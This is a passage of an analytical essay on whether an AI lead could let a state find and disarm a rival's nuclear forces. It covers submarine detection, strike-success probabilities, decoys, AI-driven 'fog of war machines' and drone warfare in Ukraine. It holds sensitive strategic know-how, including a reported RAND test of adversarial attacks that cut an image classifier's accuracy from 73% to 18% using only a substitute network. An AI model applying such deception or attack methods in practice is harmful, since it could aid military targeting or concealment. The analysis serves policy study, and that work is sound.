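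One-sided transparency of a nuclear force is therefore possible, and experts outside government were slow to recognise it. They had made a similar mistake in the 1950s, when many analysts at RAND, the research institute that advised the US Air Force, thought the United States could not locate Soviet air bases. Intelligence officers were already finding the bases by debriefing more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union. But the US advantage at sea depended on noisy Soviet submarines and a geographic bottleneck, and it didn't let the United States dictate to Moscow. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would ever have worked.

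### Why seawater protects a quiet submarine

Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines. Passive sonar only listens, so it doesn't reveal the searcher. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. It can detect a silent submarine but also alerts it, because the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo.

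False alarms make submarines hard to find with passive sonar, just as they make trucks hard to identify. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains that software searching a large area must decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether it has heard a submarine or just noise. At a million decisions an hour, a false alarm rate of one in a million would produce 24 false submarines a day, probably more than the number of real ones at sea. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but miss the quietest submarines. A longer line of microphones or a longer listening time helps, until random changes in the water scramble the signal. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

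The submarine also moves during the search. If a searcher needs time T to sweep an area once, the chance of finding a randomly wandering submarine after time t is roughly 1 − e^(−t/T). That chance is 63% after time T and 95% after 3T, but it never reaches 100%, even with a perfect sensor.

Other methods avoid sound altogether:

- **Magnetic detection** picks up the distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion shrinks with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive would reach only ten times as far.
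- **Wake detection** looks for small waves on the surface with radar satellites. Fetter and Sankaran say a shallow, fast submarine makes waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar might see if it already knew where to look. A submarine doing 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.
- **Lidar** measures reflected laser light and could find even a stationary submarine. It works only in clear weather and to a depth of about 200 metres.

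Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, assesses quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection. He calls the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Warming seas may even help submarines hide, as *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that they are shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied.

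Stefanick reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years and beyond, partly because Russia and China keep their submarines near home, where they can install the same new sensors and drones more easily than a distant enemy can. The United States also has fewer nuclear attack submarines to hunt them with, down from 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 to 50 in 2022, and it would want those for many other jobs in a war.

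By contrast, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn in *Transparent Oceans?* that keeping submarines ahead of new detection methods may become impossible. An article from City St George's, a London university, predicts that networks of intelligent machines will make even quiet submarines harder to hide. Sanchez and Stefanick seem more convincing about existing technologies, but their forecasts are a weaker guide to what happens if AI speeds up research itself.

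### What faster research could change

If AI made undersea research ten times faster, 20 years of normal progress would take two, and a forecast that submarines are safe for 20 years would no longer be very reassuring. Pruet and colleagues apply a tenfold acceleration starting by 2030 to the 12 Columbia-class missile submarines the United States is building. Before the last one made its first deployment, detection science would be 50 years of normal progress beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The researchers offer this as an illustration and say nobody can yet make a sound projection.

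Better sensors do not necessarily have proportionally longer range, as the cube law for magnetic detection shows. But a modest increase in range can greatly reduce the number of sensors needed. If each sensor could detect a submarine within one kilometre, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 3.2 million sensors, even with no overlap. At ten kilometres, it would take about 32,000. A navy could conceivably build that many, though it would still have to power them, protect them and collect their data. Pruet and colleagues mention one possible route to longer range, the discovery of superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors more practical.

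*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the leader may not need a scientific breakthrough to carry out a disarming strike, because most of what the strike requires is physically possible but too expensive. The paper says AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar and lidar satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and interceptors to stop any missiles that survive the strike.

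Pimpale's evidence on costs supports a smaller reduction more easily than a tenfold one. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48% of spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, 31 to 51% of the cost would remain, so the total would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production and launch costs would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect large savings there. A star tracker, the instrument that tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand, because testing and design account for most of the price.

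Slow, deep submarines leave no visible wake, so even much cheaper satellites could not find them that way. Pimpale relies on lidar to detect some of them, and on drones to track whatever a satellite finds. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubts that this would work at scale. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that most underwater drones have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over limited distances. AI might solve these engineering problems, so his objection is weaker against the drones of 2035 than against today's.

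The disagreement depends largely on the size of the AI lead. Stefanick expects detection and hiding to improve in parallel, while Pimpale assumes one side improves much faster. Winter-Levy's co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, accepts that a very rapid AI takeoff could change the calculation. Even then, experiments at sea would take time, and Pimpale himself expects this to limit research eventually.

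### Finding everything at once

A disarming strike has to work against all the rival's weapons at nearly the same moment, so even a small failure rate per weapon can greatly reduce the chance that the whole strike succeeds. If an attacker has the same independent chance p of finding and destroying each of 100 targets, its chance of destroying all of them is p to the power of 100.

| Success against each target | Chance of getting all 100 | Average number missed | Chance of missing five or fewer |
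|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 | 62% |
| 99% | 37% | 1 | 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 | nearly 100% |

Real failures would be correlated. Breaking one code might reveal every launcher, and overlooking one tunnel might leave ten launchers untouched. For the same average success rate, this correlation makes both a perfect strike and a disastrous one more likely.

Missile defence matters so much to Pimpale's argument because an attacker that could shoot down the missiles from five surviving launchers would need much less accurate intelligence. At 95% per target, its chance of success would rise from 0.6% to 62%, as the last column of the table shows.

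Current defences offer little of this tolerance. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the US stock at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If the interceptors fail independently, firing four at each warhead would stop it about 96% of the time, but 11 warheads would use up the whole stock, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63%. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Pimpale's solution is to put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which he thinks AI could bring within a superpower's normal defence budget. He estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build everything the strike requires.

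A surprise attack in peacetime would also relax the requirement, because fewer targets would be hidden. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and many of their submarines are in port at any given time. Existing satellites can find these garrisons and ports, so the attacker would only have to locate a handful of submarines at sea. If there were four, a 95% chance of destroying each would give an 81% chance of destroying them all, and a 99% chance would give 96%.

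Those odds look much better for the attacker than the odds against 100 targets, but they still leave at least a one-in-25 chance that a submarine survives with its missiles. The attacker would also have to destroy the silos before the rival could launch from them. Its advantage would depend on the rival's routine staying the same. If the rival suspected such a plan, it could keep more submarines at sea and send some launchers out of their garrisons every day, and the attacker would again have to search for dozens of trucks at once.

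## How rivals hide, deceive and disperse

A government that fears a disarming strike can take four kinds of countermeasures, which go well beyond changing its submarines' routine. Premise 3 of the transparency argument holds only if these countermeasures fail or come too late. Concealment keeps evidence away from the other side's sensors, while deception feeds them false evidence. Dispersal spreads forces out and keeps them moving, so each discovery is worth less and goes out of date sooner. Denial disables the sensors by jamming or attacking them.

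### What each response costs

Tunnels, camouflage nets and radio silence can conceal things for years. Iraq ran an extensive secret nuclear programme, partly at undeclared sites, and international inspectors largely missed it until 1991, as Allison and Herzog recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). But concealment makes a force less useful. A launcher can't fire from inside a tunnel, and radio silence delays orders to its crew. Searchers can also look for things that are harder to hide than the weapon, such as heaps of excavated rock or regular fuel deliveries to an empty-looking hillside.

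Dispersal makes the searcher's information out of date. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to stop its campaign against Kosovo's Albanians. Yugoslav missile crews fired and then put mock-ups where their batteries had been, according to an official in Belgrade quoted in The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo*. The trick relied on the time NATO took to study its photographs and come back. However, constant movement leaves crews less time to fight, and NATO believed it was making the Serbs' mobile systems less effective, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. A searcher can counter dispersal by shortening the time between seeing a target and striking it, something AI already does well.

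Denial can be as simple as dropping chaff, strips of metal foil that fill a radar screen with echoes. British bombers used it over Hamburg in July 1943. Lin places chaff and jamming in a long history of countermeasures, each of which followed a new way of finding or stopping aircraft and missiles. Denial is hard to conceal. A jammer's signal reveals its position, and attacking a satellite may start the war the hider wanted to avoid. The searcher can also switch frequencies or use other kinds of sensor.

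Deception can collect information as well as protect it. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes a fake radio call he made from a Ukrainian command post in January 2025. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he called for help, pretending to be in a trench whose status his own side didn't know. Two minutes later a drone showed soldiers coming out of a bunker to check the trench, so the Ukrainians learned that the Russians had already taken it. The call required almost no resources, but larger deceptions take troops and equipment away from the fighting, and Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, warn that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless. The usual counter to deception is to check each report against a different kind of source.

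An AI lead should help most against dispersal, where the searcher mainly lacks time, and somewhat against deception. It should help least against deep tunnels and radar jamming, which leave the AI nothing to analyse.

### What NATO hit in Kosovo

NATO flew over Kosovo for 11 weeks and inspected the ground afterwards, but people still disagreed about how many tanks it had hit. Of the four counts in the table, the first two come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, the third from The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo* and the fourth from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue*.

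| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon estimate, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| US Air Force report obtained by Newsweek | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Yugoslav General Nebojsa Pavkovic, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

Part of the gap comes from counting different things. NATO's 93 is the number of successful strikes, while Newsweek's 14 is the number of tanks verifiably destroyed. The Independent broke down the 181 strikes against tanks and self-propelled guns that NATO investigated. Investigators confirmed 26 kills on the ground and accepted another 67 on the evidence of several sources, for a total of 93. They classed 19 as duplicates and nine as hits on decoys, and could not confirm the other 60. NATO argued that the Serbs could easily have removed damaged vehicles. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds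 that Newsweek had only a working draft, and that the 60 unconfirmed strikes probably succeeded too.

Nine of the 181 strikes hit decoys. That is 5%, less than the campaign's reputation for fooling NATO would suggest. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, the share would be 38%. NATO sent 35 experts to 429 locations and still could not narrow the range between 5% and 38%. In a disarming strike, the attacker would want to know within minutes which missiles had survived.

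### Cheap decoys in Ukraine

Decoys are now a mass-market product. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) reports that Chinese firms sell inflatable tanks, missile launchers and aircraft, some of the aircraft for a few hundred dollars. One manufacturer, Gauss, advertises models that also imitate the heat and radio signals of real equipment. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia has imported at least 10 billion roubles' worth of Chinese goods (about $120 million) under the customs code these firms use. The code also covers sports and camping equipment, so the total doesn't show how many decoys Russia bought. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment says decoys matter more now because drones have made large equipment hard to hide.

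Both sides in the Ukraine war use decoys. *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a Russian strike recently destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16. Defense Express describes Russian troops placing a conspicuous dummy launcher near real equipment that was much better hidden. This combines deception with concealment, since a drone operator who has just found a launcher has less reason to keep searching nearby.

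Decoys can also exhaust a defender's budget. Russia mixes unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones into its attacks, each with a lens that makes it look on radar like an armed Shahed. Maurin, who now runs a decoy company, cites reports that these decoys made up half of the swarms. Each decoy costs under $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine responded by developing cheaper interceptors, including a $2,500 drone that can cost less than the decoy it destroys.

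### How many launchers decoys can save

In a nuclear strike, the attacker has a limited number of warheads and no equivalent of cheap interceptors. Suppose a rival has 100 missile launchers and gives each one nine decoys that the attacker can't distinguish from it with any sensor. The attacker faces 1,000 aim points. If it sends one warhead to each of 300 points and destroys whatever is there, it can expect to destroy 30 launchers and leave 70.

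If a better sensor rules out half of the decoys, 450 decoys and 100 launchers remain. The same 300 warheads now cover 300 of the 550 aim points and would destroy about 55 launchers on average.

| Decoys ruled out | Aim points left | Launchers destroyed | Launchers surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30 | 70 |
| Half | 550 | 55 | 45 |
| Three-quarters | 325 | 92 | 8 |
| 700 of 900 (78%) | 300 | 100 | 0 |

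The attacker gains more from ruling out the next quarter of the decoys than it did from the first half. Once it has ruled out 78% of them, it has a warhead for every remaining aim point, so even an imperfect sensor can defeat the decoys.

But the table's figures hold only if the sensor never classifies a real launcher as a decoy. If it misclassified 5% of the real launchers, five would survive no matter how many warheads the attacker had. The rival can also build more decoys. If the sensor rules out half of them, 1,800 decoys would restore the original 1,000 aim points.

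Whether the rival can afford decoys depends on how convincing they have to be. An inflatable that fools a camera may cost a few hundred dollars. A decoy costs far more if it must also fool radar, give off heat like an engine, drive out of its garrison with guards and exchange radio messages. A searcher with years of observations might rule out any decoy that failed to do even one of these.

### Making an enemy wrong, or only unsure

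Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, distinguish two kinds of deception. M-type deception makes a particular wrong answer attractive, so the enemy becomes confident in it. Before D-Day, for example, British planners persuaded the Germans to expect the landing at Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces used drones to drop loudspeakers behind Russian lines near Lyptsi and played recordings of Ukrainian voices before attacking in an unexpected place. A-type deception increases ambiguity, so the enemy doesn't know what to believe.

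M-type deception can achieve more because it leads the enemy to send its forces to the wrong place. But it requires secrecy and a good sense of what the enemy believes. NATO doctrine advises planners to reinforce an existing belief, since that is easier than changing one. A-type deception can work even after the enemy has discovered it. An attacker that knows 900 of its 1,000 aim points are decoys gains little if it doesn't know which 900. Leaving the attacker unsure may be enough for a state that only wants to deter a nuclear attack.

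Geist and Blumenthal, two RAND researchers, proposed automating this work with "fog of war machines". The hider would build a detailed model of how its own forces look to different sensors. It could then train two AI systems against each other, one producing fake signatures and the other trying to spot them, until the fakes became convincing. A planning system would combine the fake signatures with decoys and real equipment, and might arrange them into a scene that neither people nor software could interpret. The searcher would have to train its own software on whatever evidence it could collect, some of which the hider had faked.

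Geist later joined six co-authors on a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), which includes hiding versus finding among the four. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report describes AI that coordinates swarms of decoys, generates fake radio traffic and moves troops while no satellite is overhead. The AI would also deliberately reveal some real forces when that added to the confusion. The RAND team expects the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken, partly because combining evidence from many sensors is so computationally difficult. They advise the US military to look for ways to use AI in deception.

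Parts of this idea have already been worked out mathematically. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) models an observer who tries to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. The planner looks for behaviour that still serves those goals but leads the observer to any wrong conclusion, or to a specific one chosen in advance. This falls far short of showing how to hide an army, and the case for a full fog-of-war machine remains theoretical. Because Geist contributed to both RAND works, they do not independently support each other.

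If such machines work, they count against premise 3. The hider's main asset is data about its own forces, which the leader lacks, so it might manage with AI some months behind the best. But a fog-of-war machine would need data on where every real unit was. A leader that hacked into it could learn the whole deployment at once, including which decoys to ignore.

Generative AI can also fake weapons without a physical decoy. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) gives the example of synthetic pictures of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. These might fool analysts who gather pictures from social media, but a state that takes its own satellite photographs would see no launchers at the site.

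### Attacks on the image-recognition software

A hider can also try to fool the software that analyzes the images. An adversarial attack uses a neural network's mathematics to find a change to an image or object that makes the network misclassify it. In one case, researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that made software classify it as a rifle.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, another RAND report, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, tested how much an attacker needs to know about an image-classifying network to fool it. The network classified 73% of images correctly before the attack. An attacker who knew everything about the network cut its accuracy to 8%. One who had neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18%, by practising on a substitute network. Keeping the algorithm secret therefore gave little protection in this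 experiment, which used a simple network and a small public set of images.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The experiment altered digital images directly. To do that in a war, the hider would have to break into the other side's network, where it could do worse damage than altering images. Otherwise it would have to paint a pattern on the real vehicle, which could confuse a camera but would not hide the vehicle from radar and radio receivers. Ordinary methods of hiding are often cheaper and more effective.

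This finding helps the searcher less than it seems to, because the hider loses only an exotic technique and can still use camouflage nets. The RAND team also left decoys for future work. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's armed forces train troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed bad data into an opponent's systems. They also practise finding targets. Defense One (2025) describes a Chinese drone regiment that had to sort real targets from fake ones in an August 2023 drill.

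### Who adapts faster

Lin emphasises that the hider starts with an advantage because it knows its own weapons and can test countermeasures against them before a war, while the attacker has to guess what it will face. The hider must also guess to some extent, since its tests are only as good as its knowledge of the leader's sensors and software.

The leader may learn faster once fighting begins. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix for a new trick takes days to weeks, and that sending it out as a software update takes hours. Discovering the trick can take much longer, because it depends on luck, spot checks or statistical warnings. A long conventional war gives the leader many chances to discover tricks, since its troops eventually overrun a position or see a decoy tank deflate, but a disarming nuclear strike gives it none. The hider can save its best decoys for that strike,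 and the leader would learn it had been fooled only after some of the missiles had survived.

Allison and Herzog model a similar race, but for secret nuclear weapons programmes rather than forces in the field. P measures a state's ability to conceal a programme, D measures the world's ability to detect one, and concealment is ahead when P exceeds D. P starts at 20 and D at 50, reflecting a consensus that detection is well ahead today. Concealment then improves smoothly along an S-shaped curve, P(t) = 120/(1 + 5e^(−gt)), where t is time in years and g is the growth rate. Detection improves in steps, by five points in year 3 and four in year 7, because governments have tended to improve it only after a crisis. At g = 0.23, concealment overtakes detection after about 6.3 years.

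Allison and Herzog test two faster growth rates and a "moonshot" that gives detection three larger upgrades and makes it more reliable. The table shows the average number of undetected attempts to build a bomb over ten years. The last two crossover dates follow from the same equations.

| Initial doubling time for concealment | Concealment overtakes detection | Undetected attempts | With the moonshot |
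|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 |

If states also become keener to try once hiding looks easy, the fastest case without the moonshot rises from 0.40 to 1.44.

The crossover date matters so much because the chance of detection falls from 89% to 21% as concealment goes from five points behind detection to five points ahead. Yet the date depends on numbers that Allison and Herzog chose for plausibility. Starting concealment at 30 instead of 20 would bring the first crossover forward to about four years. The model's limits also ensure that concealment eventually overtakes detection, because concealment can approach 120 while detection stops at 59, or at 82 with the moonshot. In the slowest case, the moonshot keeps detection ahead for the whole decade, but by the same equations concealment overtakes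 it about four months after the decade ends.

Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the number of undetected attempts in the fastest cases. But under their equation, the number would fall by only about 6%, because it is proportional to one minus the minimum.

Premise 3's most important assumption is that AI improves concealment continuously, while detection improves only when governments act. This reasonably describes international inspectors, but a state with an AI lead might improve its own detection continuously. If detection followed the same kind of curve as concealment, with the same growth rate and ceiling, it would keep its initial lead forever. But for missile submarines and many mobile launchers, concealment is ahead today, so the leading state's detection would have to improve faster than its rivals' concealment just to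 catch up.

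## What one-sided and mutual transparency have done in war

Under premise 5 of the transparency argument, a state that finds its rival's forces still has to turn the discovery into a gain the rival cannot reverse. Past wars are the best evidence on this premise. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, now in its fifth year, both armies watch the battlefield almost constantly. In Kuwait, Lebanon and Iran, one side saw far more than the other.

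### How drones keep an army from massing

A reconnaissance-strike complex links sensors, communications and weapons so that a force can quickly hit what it sees. Soviet theorists developed the idea during the Cold War, and American strategists took it up. Halem writes in *Can the Russia-Ukraine War Transition to Maneuver Warfare?* that only the United States had a force-wide version in its conventional wars between 1991 and 2003. Russia and Ukraine are the first opponents to fight each other with roughly equal ones.

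To break through a defended line, an army has to concentrate its forces. It needs artillery to pin down the defenders, infantry to assault them and armoured vehicles to drive through the gap, all in the same area at the same time. Halem writes that drones now consistently watch the ground as far as 30 to 50 kilometres behind the front, and satellites cover the area beyond that.

Fairly patchy drone surveillance can stop an army from massing while still letting small groups through. Suppose the enemy has a 10% chance of noticing each vehicle on its way to the assembly area, and those chances are independent. A column of 30 vehicles would escape notice about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power of 30), and a single sighting can reveal the rest. Two soldiers on foot, with the same odds each, would get through unseen 81% of the time.

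A sighting leads quickly to a strike. Ukrainian units share a live map called Delta, which links drone video, other sensors and weapons, so a commander who sees a column can assign whatever drones and guns are in range. Many of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers into the target using video from an onboard camera. A single FPV drone seldom destroys a modern tank, but it can immobilise the tank long enough for artillery or more drones to destroy it.

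Both armies have responded by spreading out. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) reports that neither side has been able to mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres of the front. Since 2025 Russia has mostly attacked by infiltration. Groups of one to three soldiers slip past thinly held Ukrainian positions and gather behind them until they have enough men, usually a squad, to attack a strongpoint. If they take it, they have no large reserve nearby to push through the gap before the defenders close it. The result is positional war, in which armies fight constantly over villages and tree lines but can't advance far.

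### How deep the kill zone is, and how little land changes hands

Soldiers call the area where drones make any movement dangerous the kill zone. The Institute for the Study of War put its depth at 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line in May 2026. In October, Myre (2026) gave a width of about 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*. In late November, the French analyst Clément Molin described the main belt on the Russian side as reaching up to 30 kilometres, according to DonPress' *Военный аналитик назвал особенности украинской килл-зоны на фронте* (2026). He said it had been a narrow strip near the first line of defence in 2025. The estimates don't share a definition, but the zone has clearly grown as drones have gained range.

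An attacker loses many more soldiers when infiltrating a deeper zone. Suppose a soldier has a 95% chance of getting safely through each kilometre. He would survive a five-kilometre zone 77% of the time and a 25-kilometre zone only 28% of the time. To get ten men to a rally point, the attacker would have to send about 13 across the shorter zone but 36 across the longer one. The soldiers who carry supplies forward and the wounded back face the same danger. The chief doctor of a military hospital in Kharkiv said in Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) that the average evacuation now took more than three days.

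Russia's advance slowed from 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025 to 2.9 in the first four months of 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War, which doesn't count areas that Russian soldiers have only infiltrated. Since then the two sides have traded small areas, and analysts don't always agree on who gained. The table compares the institute's monthly figures with DeepState's, from Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*, and Black Bird Group's, from Костенко (2026), *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*. The institute's October figure is the difference between the 167 square kilometres Russia lost and the 140 it took or consolidated, as reported by Первак in *Війська РФ втрачають позиції на полі бою другий місяць поспіль*.

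| 2026 | Institute for the Study of War | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| April | Russia lost 116 km² | Russia gained 141 km² (DeepState) |
| October | Russia lost 27 km² | |
| November | Russia gained under 20 km² | Russia lost 88 km² (Black Bird Group) |

Much of the disagreement is probably about infiltrated ground. Grenada Chronicle's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, gives the institute's figures for November. Russian troops extended their presence across 232 square kilometres, including places they did not control, and Ukraine cleared or liberated 214. The institute's net Russian gain of 18 square kilometres therefore seems to depend on counting places where a few Russians were hiding. The amounts are tiny either way, since even the 116 square kilometres that Russia lost in April were about 0.02% of Ukraine's roughly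 604,000.

### What the drones miss

The Institute for the Study of War calls the battlefield "partially transparent", and both armies exploit the gaps. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn write in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* that Ukrainian troops increasingly attack and resupply at night, in bad weather or under trees. Tanks spend most of their time hidden under netting but still come out in towns and in poor weather. Russian infiltrators use underground passages.

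Each side also destroys the other's means of surveillance. Ukrainian interceptor drones have brought down thousands of mid-sized Russian reconnaissance drones, which the Kyiv Independent says has severely hampered Russian surveillance. Ukraine has also struck radars and jamming stations. An army on this front has to keep fighting for transparency, and can lose it in some sectors but not others.

The largest surprise came in August 2024, when Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region. Russian drones and satellites could observe the Ukrainian brigades gathering near the border, but could not reveal their orders. Few people knew the plan, and the build-up could pass for reinforcement of a border that Ukraine had good reason to defend. The Ukrainians found a weakly held stretch of border and seized around 1,000 square kilometres, in what Halem considers the only major operational manoeuvre since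 November 2022. Russia had retaken the land by March 2025.

### Other explanations for the stalemate

The best reason to doubt that drones caused the stalemate is that small attack drones arrived in large numbers only after the front had stopped moving. The front last shifted significantly in November 2022, when Ukraine recovered the part of Kherson region west of the Dnipro river. Reuters reports that drones inflicted less than 10% of casualties that year, compared with up to 80% in 2025.

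Mines are one alternative explanation. In the summer of 2023 Ukraine committed between 12 and 20 brigades to an offensive in the south and gained almost nothing. Russian engineers had laid minefields several belts deep, and Ukraine had too few aircraft, shells and mine-clearing vehicles to get through them. Halem also blames weaknesses in both armies. Ukraine is short of infantry and of staff officers who can coordinate large operations, while Russia has more men but trains them badly. The western front in the First World War was also deadlocked for years, without drones.

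These explanations are compatible with transparency, though. Drones were already correcting artillery fire in 2022 and 2023, so surveillance helped kill people even when the drones carried no bombs. Minefields are also far more dangerous under observation, because an unobserved army can take its time clearing them. Mines, shortages and poor command may be enough to explain why the front froze in 2022 and 2023, but drones better explain why it stayed frozen after both armies had had years to learn and re-equip.

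### What Ukraine's drone advantage achieved in 2026

The two sides' drone forces have not stayed equal. As the war approached its fifth year, Halem judged that Russia was getting better results from strikes 30 to 50 kilometres behind the front, but by May 2026 the Kyiv Independent and the Institute for the Study of War both considered Ukraine ahead.

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in early May that Ukrainian strikes more than 20 kilometres behind the front had doubled since March and quadrupled since February. A Ukrainian drone expert told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had kept its supplies and command posts 60 to 80 kilometres back before the campaign, and had since moved them back to 100 to 120 kilometres or farther. Several changes helped Ukraine. In February Russian forces lost access to Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, and they have no equivalent.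 Ukraine also concentrated on striking Russian air defences, which made it easier for later drones to get through. Its drones were cheap as well. The Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses for these strikes, costs around $5,000, while a Russian Lancet with a similar range and warhead costs about $68,000.

Ukraine used the advantage to move again. In February it retook about 200 square kilometres in five days, according to Horowitz and colleagues. In March its armoured vehicles reached points 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions. The Institute for the Study of War says Ukraine could not bring such vehicles that close to the Russian kill zone in 2025. But neither army could yet turn a local success into a deep advance, and monthly gains stayed small. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, judges it very likely that Russia's autumn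 offensive in eastern Ukraine is spent, but finds that Ukraine gained no ground in the last week of November.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to seeing more. The Institute for the Study of War credits better planning and a new corps structure as well as drones, and says no single cause explains the change. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that visibility alone was not decisive, and that filtering information and acting on it faster than the enemy mattered more. It finds that AI has helped mainly by shortening this process. This lends some support to the transparency argument, since a large AI lead should help most with speeding up that process. The reversal within about a year weakens that support, because it suggests that an edge of this size can pass from one side to the other before the first has won anything permanent with it.

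Land may also be the wrong measure. Ukraine's General Staff estimates that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in November, up from 54,400 in October. These are Ukraine's figures for its enemy's losses, but the Institute for the Study of War also reports that Russian losses have exceeded recruitment since December 2025. If that continued long enough, Ukraine could win by exhausting the Russian army without breaking through.

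So far the Kremlin has not given way. The institute thinks the shortage of soldiers is probably why President Vladimir Putin is stepping up missile and drone attacks on Ukraine over the winter, according to *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026). Horowitz and colleagues doubt that Ukraine's gains make a settlement more likely while Putin refuses to negotiate. A moderate advantage in seeing and striking the enemy has helped Ukraine stop a larger country, but it has not let Ukraine dictate terms.

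### Iraq in 1991

The gap was far wider in the 1991 Gulf War. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) calls that war the "canonical demonstration" of the idea that a force which sees more and strikes more accurately can beat a larger one.

After Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, the American-led coalition had more than five months to study the Iraqi army from satellites and aircraft. Most of that army sat in fixed positions in open desert. Once the bombing started in January, a new American radar plane could also follow moving columns of vehicles. Iraq had no satellites and didn't dare send up reconnaissance aircraft.

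Iraq's blindness mattered as much as what the coalition could see. The Americans moved two army corps hundreds of kilometres west along the Saudi border without an effective Iraqi response. US Marines off the coast encouraged Iraqi commanders to keep expecting a landing. After 38 days of bombing, the two corps drove around the end of the Iraqi line, and the ground war was over within days.

Surveillance was not the only reason the coalition won so easily. On February 26 an American cavalry regiment ran into tanks of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, during a sandstorm that kept most aircraft away. The Americans had not known exactly where the tanks were, but they won because their thermal sights worked through the dust and their crews were much better trained. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has used this battle to argue that advanced technology produced such a lopsided result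 only because the Iraqis also made mistakes, such as digging their positions badly and failing to post lookouts. The coalition's surveillance also had failures, including the hunt for Scud launchers.

Iraq lost Kuwait and could not take it back, so the coalition achieved its goal. Saddam Hussein crushed uprisings that spring and ruled for another 12 years, until an invasion removed him. The coalition chose not to march on Baghdad in 1991, so the war didn't test whether it could have imposed a new government. The war does show that one-sided transparency can give an army an irreversible victory when the aim is to drive a conventional force out of a particular place and a large ground army is ready to do it.

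### Hezbollah in 2024

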